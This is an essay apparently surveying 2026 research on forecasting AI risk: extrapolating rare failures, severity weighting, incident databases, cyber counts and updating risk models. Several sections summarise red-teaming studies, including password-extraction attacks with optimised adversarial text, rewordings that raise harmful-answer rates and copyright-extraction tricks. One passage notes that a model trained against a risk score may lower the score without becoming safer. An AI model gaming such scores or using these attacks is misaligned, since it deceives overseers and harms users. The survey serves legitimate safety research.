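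Another test used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers gave the model different background instructions and forecast the highest probability that it would choose the bad option. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Forecasts matter most when no instruction in the test made the model prefer the bad option. The advantage was much smaller in those cases, with an error of 14 points compared with 18 for the simpler method.

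Jones and colleagues tested the method only up to about a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They expect the method to extend that far, but they had no way to check. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This might be roughly true for ordinary users, but attackers change their queries when the old ones stop working.

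### What the test set leaves out

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) derives the sources of the method's errors mathematically. When its assumptions hold, the method tends to overestimate risk. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale such a score is on average closer to a one-in-1,800 event. The tenth-highest score is almost exactly as rare as the method assumes. Because the error is larger for the highest score, the fitted line is too steep, and the overestimate grows as the line extends further. Its size depends on the shape of the tail and the length of the extrapolation, so it is not a reliable safety margin. A different rule for placing the points removes the bias.

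If the test misses a kind of failure, the forecast will instead be too low, often by a much larger margin. In one experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, a model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. Most attempts used ordinary tricks, but 0.32% contained text that an algorithm had optimised to break the model. A test of 44 attempts has an 87% chance of containing none of the optimised ones, while 891 attempts in use have a 94% chance of containing at least one. If scores on the ordinary attempts contain no information about scores on the optimised ones, no statistical method can predict the second from the first alone.

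The problem also occurs with real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050 and were too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only a third of the time. This may be because one language model wrote all their requests for a given substance from the same instruction, which probably made the requests more alike than prompts from thousands of different people.

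Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures fall on the line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A version that changes the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Without a restriction that they normally include, training made the model more predictable by making it less safe. The squared error fell by almost 90%, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 11% to over 50%. Even with the restriction, a model may learn to lower a risk score without becoming safer, so a company that trains against such a score should check the result with measurements that it didn't use in training.

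### Finding rare outputs with fewer samples

A forecast of this kind needs an elicitation probability for every test query, and estimating these by brute force takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five openly available models and sampled 10,000 answers to each question. When Llama-3.1-8B was set to always output the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. With the usual random sampling, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer in 10,000.

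Their more efficient method is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose that 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and their average weight is 1/2,000. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version would contain about 100 harmful ones, while 500 from the original would have a 95% chance of containing none. In the experiments, the method matched the brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

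Because the estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could also study the effect of wording. They had another model rephrase 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when the question was reworded with the same meaning. This is a serious problem for forecasts based on benchmarks with fixed wording, because real users will phrase the same request in thousands of ways.

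The researchers also used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every question had versions in both groups. The result shows that the method can handle new wordings of familiar questions, but not how well it would handle new kinds of question.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend a model in varying proportions with a version of it that no longer refuses requests. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, then extrapolate to estimate the original model's rate. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as the original's share of the blend grew. The method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than brute force, but this was shown only for separating prompts that succeeded at least once in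 100,000 tries from those that never did, and only on one small model. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers usually lack.

### From a failure to its cost

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

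Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate by prevalence, the share of real queries that ask for the behaviour in question. They illustrate this using prevalence estimates from WildChat and an older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Requests not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
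| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The failure rates differ by less than a factor of nine, but the frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. The last column applies the paper's formula to the paper's inputs. The paper reports the equivalent of 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but these figures don't fit those inputs and reverse the order of the two categories.

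Estimating harm from the frequency of failures also requires the severity of each failure and the chance that a failure has any consequences. Yu and colleagues work through an example in which users trick GPT-4 Turbo into reproducing copyrighted text and the company faces legal claims.

| Factor | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails when a user tries to trick it | 0.6% | Measured on a benchmark |
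| Queries that try to trick it | 1% | Counted in WildChat, but includes tricks for every purpose |
| Failures that lead to a legal claim | 0.2% | Inferred from records of litigation and infringement |
| Queries per year | 3.6 million | Estimate for a medium-sized platform |
| Cost of a claim | $31,591 | Damages in copyright cases |

The platform receives 36,000 such queries a year and the model fails on 216 of them. These failures lead to 0.43 legal claims, at an expected cost of about $13,600. Yu and colleagues round this to $10,000 and call it an order-of-magnitude illustration.

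The failure rate has the best data, because anyone with access to the model can measure it again. But it applies to the benchmark's prompts, and the experiments with rewording show that it may be a poor guide to the rate on real ones. The prevalence figure is based on real data but measures something broader than the formula requires. If only one trick in twenty is about copyright, the expected cost falls to about $700. The chance of a legal claim is the weakest number, because it is based on infringement in general and nobody knows whether copyright owners would notice a violation in a private chat.

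The severity estimate is also based on data, but it uses an average on a logarithmic scale, which is far below the ordinary average when a few cases are very expensive. The paper's high-severity value is $2.9 million, two standard deviations above the middle. If damages follow a bell curve with that spread on a logarithmic scale, the ordinary average is about $400,000 and the expected cost is about $175,000 a year. Copyright is also an unusually easy case because courts put a price on each violation, and no comparable record exists for most harms from AI.

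How many people use a model can matter more than how often it fails. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on conversations with US teenagers about mental health. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the researchers' standard for a good response in 12.5% of the tests involving a suicide attempt. But the estimated total burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because the researchers assumed that OpenAI's platform had a 59% share of use and Anthropic's had 3%. This is not an estimate of how many teenagers came to harm.

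### From harm to a recorded incident

Forecasts of incidents eventually have to face a count of real ones. The Stanford AI Index recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, who see the rise as a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment. The counts alone can't show this, because they also depend on how many people use AI and how many incidents get reported:

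recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to separate the three factors. They describe six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, record it, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. If half the cases passed each filter, the database would contain one harm in 64. If a new law then raised the share passing the reporting filter from 50% to 80%, the count would rise by 60% without any change in the harm.

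Some harms are also more likely than others to be reported and recorded. A bizarre chatbot answer that shocks an American user may be in the news the same day, while a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain neighbourhoods in a country with little English-language press may never appear in an incident database.

There is no agreed definition of a single incident. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held 9,218, although both rely mainly on news reports. Part of the difference is that the OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so an event that stays in the news for months can appear several times.

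### Which harms AI caused

AI is particularly hard to recognise as a cause when people use it to commit crimes that existed before it. Americans reported $8.65 billion of losses from investment fraud to the FBI in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues note that complaints mentioning AI accounted for $632 million (7%) of this. But cryptocurrency investment scams, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media, accounted for $7.28 billion (84%). The share of losses attributed to AI therefore depends on whether one counts only cases where victims noticed AI or all cases where criminals probably used it. Both figures leave out unreported losses. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or consumer organisation, which would make the number of victims about 20 times the number of complaints.

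Neither 7% nor 84% measures uplift, because no incident database records how much the same victims would have lost if the scammers had not used AI. A forecaster who checks a prediction of uplift against a count of AI-related incidents is comparing two different quantities.

### Dividing by the amount of use

If recorded incidents triple while use grows tenfold, total harm rises but harm per use falls by 70%, assuming the share of harms recorded stays the same. If better reporting doubles that share, the true number of harms rises by only half and harm per use falls by 85%. If the share halves, the true number rises sixfold and harm per use falls by 40%.

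The framework sorts risks by the direction of both trends.

| | Use is growing | Use is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use is rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use is falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A risk is "unclassifiable" if the data can't establish one of the directions. The label "mitigating" can mislead because total harm may still be growing quickly. A developer needs to measure harm per use to tell whether its safeguards work, but a hospital planning for next year needs an estimate of total harm.

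Driverless cars have some of the best incident data, because US manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes. Reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so incidents per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The 2025 mileage depends on the share of all driverless miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator, which they estimate at either 49% or 68%. Using one of these estimates instead of their average gives a rate between about 4.4 and 7.5. That whole range is below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion that the rate fell is fairly secure despite the uncertain mileage.

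Their main case is much less secure. They estimate how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

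The framework classifies this risk as "mitigating". To allow for error in the four estimates, the researchers run a Monte Carlo simulation, which gives 59% weight to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating".

The fall from 60% to 33% comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own tests. The company published how often successive models gave undesired responses in difficult conversations about self-harm, and Mengesha and colleagues applied those rates to all self-harm conversations on every chatbot. Ordinary conversations about self-harm are probably easier to handle than the test cases, so the true rates may be much lower. Other companies' chatbots may also have improved at a different speed. The calculation is a reasonable use of scarce data, but it is closer to another extrapolation from test results than to a count of harm.

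The incident databases could not have replaced it. An automated search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 individual harms, nearly all from two entries that summarised a general problem. The rise was therefore sixfold when counted by entries but at least 5,000-fold when counted by harms.

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. Attackers don't announce their attempts and companies rarely report the ones that fail, so nobody knows how many attacks are attempted. The data on outcomes were also contradictory. In the reports they used, confirmed breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in which organisations contributed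 data. None of the reports recorded whether the attackers had used AI, so the researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated attackers did.

### Cyber indicators that moved apart in 2026

The cyber models described earlier forecast attacks and losses, but the most frequently updated public count is of vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could exploit. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by November 13. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. In June 2026, an international association of security teams expected about 66,000 for the year, according to *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026).

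A recorded vulnerability is a flaw that someone has found, and most flaws exist for years before anyone finds them. A rising count can therefore mean that software is getting safer, if developers fix the flaws and users install the fixes. Part of the rise also came from organisations adding old flaws to the records.

Attackers exploit few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published. Cornelißen gives the same 1.4% in November and describes the share as stable. But even if the share is stable, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the number published doubles. At 1.4%, 48,150 published flaws would mean about 670 exploited ones, and 100,222 would mean about 1,400.

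The share changed from one year to the next. It was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, and VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). Going from 884 to 1,400 would be a rise of about 60%. Most of it would have to come from the second half of 2026, because the 495 in the first half were only 12% above half the 2025 total.

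A separate count by Google's threat researchers also rose, from an average of 10.5 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, 2026). Google's numbers are far lower than VulnCheck's, so a forecast has to specify which count it predicts.

The 1.4% is also easy to misread as the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw. VulnCheck's count includes old flaws that attackers exploited for the first time. For 2025, CyberScoop reports a VulnCheck count of 422 exploited flaws that were published that year, fewer than half of the 884. Attackers have also had little time to exploit flaws published in the autumn. When the number of new flaws is rising quickly, this delay temporarily lowers the share exploited, even if attackers will eventually exploit the same proportion as before.

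AI's contribution is as hard to establish here as it is for fraud. A VulnCheck researcher quoted by Cornelißen considers AI-assisted searching the main reason for the surge. Yet VulnCheck's report attributes only 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI tools, though Google's researchers believe public data undercount AI-found vulnerabilities. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 (1.3%), about the same as the overall share. But those 1,061 may not be typical if most of the vulnerabilities AI finds are not credited to it.

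Reports of attacks and breaches rose much more sharply. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, the total for October would be about 1,600, at least eight times the monthly level in the spring.

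These figures are compatible with a steady exploited share, because each flaw counts once in the share, however many victims it has. If attackers exploit 1,000 flaws against an average of 20 organisations each, they hit 20,000 organisations. If AI lets them reach 100 organisations per flaw, the number rises to 100,000 and the exploited share does not change. This explanation fits the British agency's description of attacks that were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. Many attacks also need no software flaw, because the attacker logs in with a stolen password.

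The Japanese figures are closer to harm, but they could rise without an increase in attacks. One breach at a company that stores data for many others could produce hundreds of reports, and publicity about AI attacks could lead more organisations to check their systems and notify the regulator. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the count doesn't show how many would have happened without it. To tell an increase in attacks from an increase in reporting, a forecaster would need to know how many separate intrusions led to the 830 reports and how long each went undetected.

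## Checking a risk model and updating it

An insurer can test a model of flood losses against records of past floods, but there are no such records for AI-enabled catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues, in their September 2026 account of a workshop with 22 experts, describe the problem as circular because nobody can validate a risk model without outcomes to compare it with, yet the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes. The participants proposed partial checks but did not resolve the problem.

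Some quantities would be hard to check even with good records. One example is the chance that a certain kind of attacker beats a certain kind of defence, which is a rate under stated assumptions. Lorenz and Fritz point out that any single success or failure is consistent with a wide range of rates.

### Backtests on common harms

Fraud and ransomware happen often enough to backtest a risk model on them. The forecaster gives the model only what people knew at the start of some past year, runs it, and compares the predicted losses with the recorded ones. Later knowledge is hard to keep out, especially if an LLM supplies estimates and its training data cover that year.

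Workshop participants warned that sources differ widely in how much damage they report. If one source's estimate of last year's losses is twice another's, the estimates can't be used to distinguish a model that predicts a 50% rise from one that predicts no change, but they could still be evidence against a model that predicts a tenfold rise.

A backtest on common crimes can check a forecast of rarer ones only where the two forecasts share estimates. If a model predicts fraud well, its estimate of how quickly criminals adopt AI is probably reasonable, and a forecast of attacks on the power grid may use the same estimate. But data on fraud losses can't show whether a group could coordinate attacks on dozens of power companies at once.

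Waiting for rare events is too slow a way to tell good forecasts from bad ones. In GovAI's survey on computer worms, the median cybersecurity expert gave a 41% chance of a $10 billion attack in a year if AI had the relevant capability, and the median superforecaster gave 15%. A year without an attack is 1.44 times as probable under the lower forecast (85% against 59%). Eight such years in a row would favour the lower forecast by about 19 to one, but only if AI and cyber defences stayed the same throughout.

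### Scoring short-range forecasts

Forecasts about the next few months provide feedback much sooner. A common measure is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that an AI model will pass some cyber test by June scores 0.09 if one does and 0.49 if none does. Lower scores are better, and forecasters who are regularly too confident get worse averages over many questions.

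Such scores are a weak test of forecasts of very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives every disaster on a list a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of the disasters happens, it takes about 330 independent questions for the evidence to favour the second forecaster by 20 to one.

Many recent risk forecasts come from AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now match the best human forecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range and on topics with plenty of data. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but its objection is sound for risk models, whose most important questions are long-range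 and have little data.

Nearly every link in a risk model is a conditional probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, reports that the institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the post expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. Collecting better evidence will be slow, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, a hundred questions will yield about ten scores.

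### Trials of a single link

Jackson and colleagues recommend experiments that test one part of a model, such as a randomised trial of how much AI helps novice hackers. Researchers should compare the result with the model's estimate before using the result to update the model, because a result that has already set a parameter can't also test it. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was a fair test in this sense, because forecasters had fixed their forecasts in advance.

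A trial of this kind measures how often people succeed when they try, but not how many people would try. It covers only the AI models its participants used.

Lorenz and Fritz apply a similar idea to the estimator instead of the link. In their test with hidden benchmark scores, estimates from the GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 panels were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. The panels' uncertainty estimates were less accurate. Across all five language models tested, the stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

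On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden AI system was better than every system the panel had seen. Forecasts of future risk always have to extrapolate beyond known systems, so the average error on known systems probably understates their error.

### Checks that need no outcomes

The simplest check of the model itself is to vary one input over its plausible range and see how much the result changes. If the result hardly changes, an error in that input matters little. If the conclusion reverses, the forecaster should report the range of results instead of a single number.

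Workshop participants also suggested checking whether estimates from different experts give the same ranking of factors by Shapley value, the share of the change in risk attributed to each factor. In this invented example, two panels of experts estimate how much AI multiplies each factor in the yearly loss from a cyberattack.

| Factor | Panel A | Share | Panel B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 2.0 | 50% | 1.4 | 48% |
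| Attempts per attacker | 1.2 | 13% | 1.1 | 14% |
| Chance of success | 1.5 | 29% | 1.25 | 32% |
| Loss per success | 1.1 | 7% | 1.05 | 7% |
| Total loss | 3.96 | | 2.02 | |

The panels rank the factors in the same order, although panel A expects losses to quadruple and panel B expects them to double. Jackson and colleagues see such agreement as a good sign, because two models can give different estimates of total damage and still rank the same safeguard first. The agreement doesn't help a regulator who has to decide whether losses will exceed three times the baseline. The ranking would also be stable if both panels made the same mistake.

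Another check is to plant errors in a model and see whether a reviewer finds them. Murray and colleagues' reviewer caught all three planted errors, but this isn't conclusive, because a reviewer who catches only 37% of errors would catch all three about 5% of the time. The result matters because the models have few reviewers. In SaferAI's study of nine cyberattacks, Barrett and colleagues had one expert review each baseline and one expert review all the uplift estimates from the LLMs.

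Disagreement can also help researchers find badly worded questions. Lorenz and Fritz found a systematic gap between the estimates of their LLM panels and those of the human experts on ransomware. They read the written rationales and traced the gap to an ambiguity in what the question asked people to assume. The estimates became consistent after they clarified the question. But researchers who reword questions only when the answers disagree will end up with more agreement than the evidence supports.

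### Scenarios that nobody modelled

None of these checks can detect a scenario that the model leaves out. Workshop participants thought that many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover only part of what could go wrong. Murray and colleagues' lists of attackers, targets and types of attack allow 560 combinations, and the cyber study modelled nine of them. Those nine cover far more than 9/560 of the risk, since the researchers looked for common and realistic attacks, but nobody knows what share they cover.

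The selection also favours kinds of attack that have happened before over entirely new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-written worm. Murray and colleagues think such new attacks are a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, which is reasonable for one year but much less so for five.

Several simplifications in the models also lower the estimates. The models leave out unlisted ways an attack could succeed. They don't account for the fact that higher success rates tend to attract more attackers, and they probably underestimate losses that come mostly from a few extreme events.

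A lower bound is good enough for finding some of the largest risks or comparing safeguards, but not for declaring a system safe. An incomplete model gives a lower bound only if its estimates for the scenarios it covers aren't too high. If the covered attacks cause $10 million in damage and the missing ones $15 million, a model that estimates $40 million for the covered attacks overestimates the $25 million total.

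### Updating a rate from new incidents

When incidents occur, Bayes' rule shows how much to revise the estimated risk. Suppose incidents of a given kind happen independently at an unknown average rate per year. A gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate parameter *b* is a convenient way to describe beliefs about that rate. Its average is a/b, and it carries as much information as a record of *a* incidents in *b* years.

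A forecaster who starts with a shape of 2 and a rate parameter of 1 expects 2 incidents a year. If *n* recorded incidents then occur in *t* years, and databases record a share *r* of all incidents,

new expected rate = (a + n) / (b + r × t)

With six incidents in half a year, all of them recorded, the estimated rate becomes (2 + 6) / (1 + 0.5), or about 5.3 a year. The 90% interval moves from 0.4–4.7 to 2.7–8.8. The estimate stays well below the rate of 12 a year calculated from the latest six months alone, because the prior counts as a full year of evidence.

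If databases record only half of all incidents, half a year of records counts as a quarter of a year of complete records. The expected rate becomes 8 / 1.25, or 6.4. The share recorded can't be estimated from the six incidents alone, so it has to come from another source, such as a survey of victims.

The update may be unreliable, because under the original beliefs the probability of six or more incidents in half a year was only 0.7%. The forecaster may have been unlucky, but more likely the prior was too confident or the rate has changed. The formula assumes a constant rate.

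### When capability changes the rate

Suppose the forecaster had ten years of records instead, with 20 incidents. The starting estimate is again 2 a year, but six incidents in the next half year raise it only to 26 / 10.5, or about 2.5. If attackers got much better AI tools at the start of that half year, most of the record describes conditions that no longer hold.

The simplest remedy is to discount the old data. If the ten years count at a tenth of their weight, they are equivalent to 2 incidents in one year, and the estimate rises to 5.3. Heavier discounting makes the estimate respond faster to change, but also makes it more sensitive to chance because it depends on fewer incidents.

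A better remedy, if the evidence exists, is to include capability in the model. If the new tools triple the rate, half a year with them should produce as many incidents as a year and a half without them. The baseline rate is then 26 / 11.5, or about 2.3 incidents a year, and the current rate is three times that, about 6.8. The old records still count in full, but the answer now depends on the factor of three, which usually comes from expert judgement.

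### Averaging several models

Weather forecasters often run several models and combine their predictions. In Bayesian model averaging, each model gets a weight that depends on how well it predicted past observations. Jackson and colleagues report that this method produces well-calibrated probabilities in weather forecasting, with narrower ranges than the raw collection of forecasts. They recommend trying it for AI risk.

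Suppose model A predicts 4 incidents a year and model B predicts 10, and a forecaster initially trusts them equally. Six incidents then occur in half a year. The probability of exactly six incidents in that time is 1.2% under model A and 14.6% under model B, so model B's weight rises from 50% to 92%. The combined forecast rises from 7 to about 9.5 incidents a year.

The same weights apply to everything else the models predict. If model A puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at 1% and model B at 20%, the combined chance rises from 10.5% to 18.6%, although no catastrophe or near miss has occurred. That is justified only if a model that predicts ordinary incidents well is also better at predicting catastrophes. Weather services can test this kind of assumption because they get new observations every day, but AI risk modellers can't, so it is safer to show the two catastrophe estimates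 side by side than to average them.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share inputs. If *k* models are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Even a thousand of them would be worth less than 1.3. Models that take their estimates from the same language model, the same small pool of experts or the same benchmark could easily have errors this similar.

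Jackson and colleagues also want research groups to share components, such as standard lists of attack steps, which would save work and make results easier to compare. But a mistake in a shared component would appear in every model that uses it. A reasonable compromise is to share definitions and the format of results while each group makes its own estimates.

### Deciding when to update

Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally preferred to react to events rather than follow only a fixed calendar. A yearly review could come far too late during rapid change and waste effort in a quiet period. Jackson and colleagues list four events that could trigger an update:

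- the release of a significantly more capable AI model
- the documentation of a new kind of attack campaign
- the results of a new capability evaluation
- the failure of one of the model's core assumptions

The last trigger works only if someone has written the assumptions down. The participants therefore proposed recording the assumptions behind every parameter, along with the evidence for each assumption and the modellers' confidence in it. Maintainers would then watch threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI models for signs that an assumption no longer holds.

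For SaferAI's nine cyber models, such a record would have listed Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% on Cybench as the state of the art, and someone would have had to revise that entry well before scores reached 93% in July 2026. Revisions to the estimated doubling time of cyber capabilities would have been another obvious reason for an update.

AI companies hold many of the usage logs, so this kind of monitoring needs their cooperation. Participants also thought that no organisation should both support a risk model and audit it. Some months see several major AI releases, so updating the risk model for every stronger AI model could overwhelm a small team. A threshold would help, for example by requiring an update only when a new result would change some parameter by more than its stated uncertainty.

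### CENTRY, a proposal for continual updating

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose to automate updating the risk model for a single AI system in use. Their software would monitor the system's inputs and outputs and maintain a probability distribution over three hidden, slowly changing risk states, one each for the system's data, hardware and model. A fourth hidden state would track ordinary changes in behaviour from one interaction to the next.

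The software repeatedly predicts the system's next output, measures how surprising the actual output is, infers which hidden states could explain the surprise, and adjusts its own parameters. It can also change the system's configuration when the estimated risk from one component exceeds a limit.

In the paper's example, a clinician asks an AI assistant about combining two drugs. The assistant answers confidently, without giving a source or advising the clinician to consult anyone. The monitor had assigned this kind of answer a probability of only 4%, so the surprise is −ln(0.04), or 3.2, which exceeds the alarm threshold of 2.5. The monitor then calculates a 97.7% probability that the data component is at elevated risk, compared with 1.1% for hardware and 3.6% for the model. It disables an unreliable document source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give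 a confident answer.

Banerjee and Raju chose all of these numbers for illustration, and nobody has tested CENTRY experimentally. They prove many theorems about it, but each depends on assumptions that someone would have to verify for a particular system. They also propose tests, such as deliberately degrading the data and checking that only the data rating rises. That test is essential because bad data and a bad model may produce the same odd answers, and when they do, observation alone can't distinguish them.

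The example also has a problem with false alarms. An assistant that behaved exactly as predicted would still give the unusual kind of answer 4% of the time, and each of those answers would set off the alarm. Banerjee and Raju use the alarm only to direct further investigation, but at a million questions a day, that would mean 40,000 investigations a day.

Even a working version would cover only a small part of a risk forecast. Its ratings describe hidden states of one AI system, and someone would still have to link them to the number of people harmed. It has no variables for how many criminals there are or how well their targets defend themselves.

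### How accurate the capability forecasts were

The capability forecast in a risk model can be clearly checked against what happened within a year or two, unlike most other parts of the model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

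| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | AI solves a major open maths problem around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
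| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd had expected faster progress on both benchmarks than most forecasters. His forecast of a 6-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 was on track in October, but his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too high. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, but Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts.

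Todd attributes many of his misses to one mistake, which was that he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024. He did this because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress would last. If other forecasters did the same, the misses in the table are closer to one shared error than to six separate ones, and they don't show that forecasters will always underestimate the pace of progress.

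An earlier set of forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Forecasters did worse on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The good average should give a risk modeller little reassurance, because Cybench is one of the two benchmarks that SaferAI's cyber models depend on.

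### Correcting the input does not correct the links

After a miss like this, rerunning the model with the higher capability corrects only that input. The estimates of what attackers do at each level of capability stay the same, and they may be too high.

Suppose a model forecasts medium capability for next year, and its experts expect 60 successful attacks at that level. Capability turns out to be high, a level at which the same experts expected 240, and investigators count 70. The original forecast looks almost right because two errors cancelled each other. Correcting the capability raises the prediction to 240, more than three times the number counted. The modeller should still make the correction because it exposes an error later in the chain, though the modeller can't locate it from the total alone.

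Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, even though they had underestimated how capable AI would be. If they had known, many would probably have predicted larger effects and been wrong. In biology, the forecasts for the virology test and the laboratory trial missed in opposite directions, so raising every estimate after the first mistake would have made the second one worse.

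A capability surprise also moves a risk model into the range where its other estimates have the least support. Experts had to guess the effect of an AI that didn't yet exist. Once it exists, they can try it, read reports of its misuse and estimate its effect again. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to rerun a well-known expert study of sea-level rise with observations published after it, and the new evidence refined the estimates. Researchers could update a cyber risk model in the same way after each major AI release.

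## How sparse measurement of intermediate variables limits accuracy

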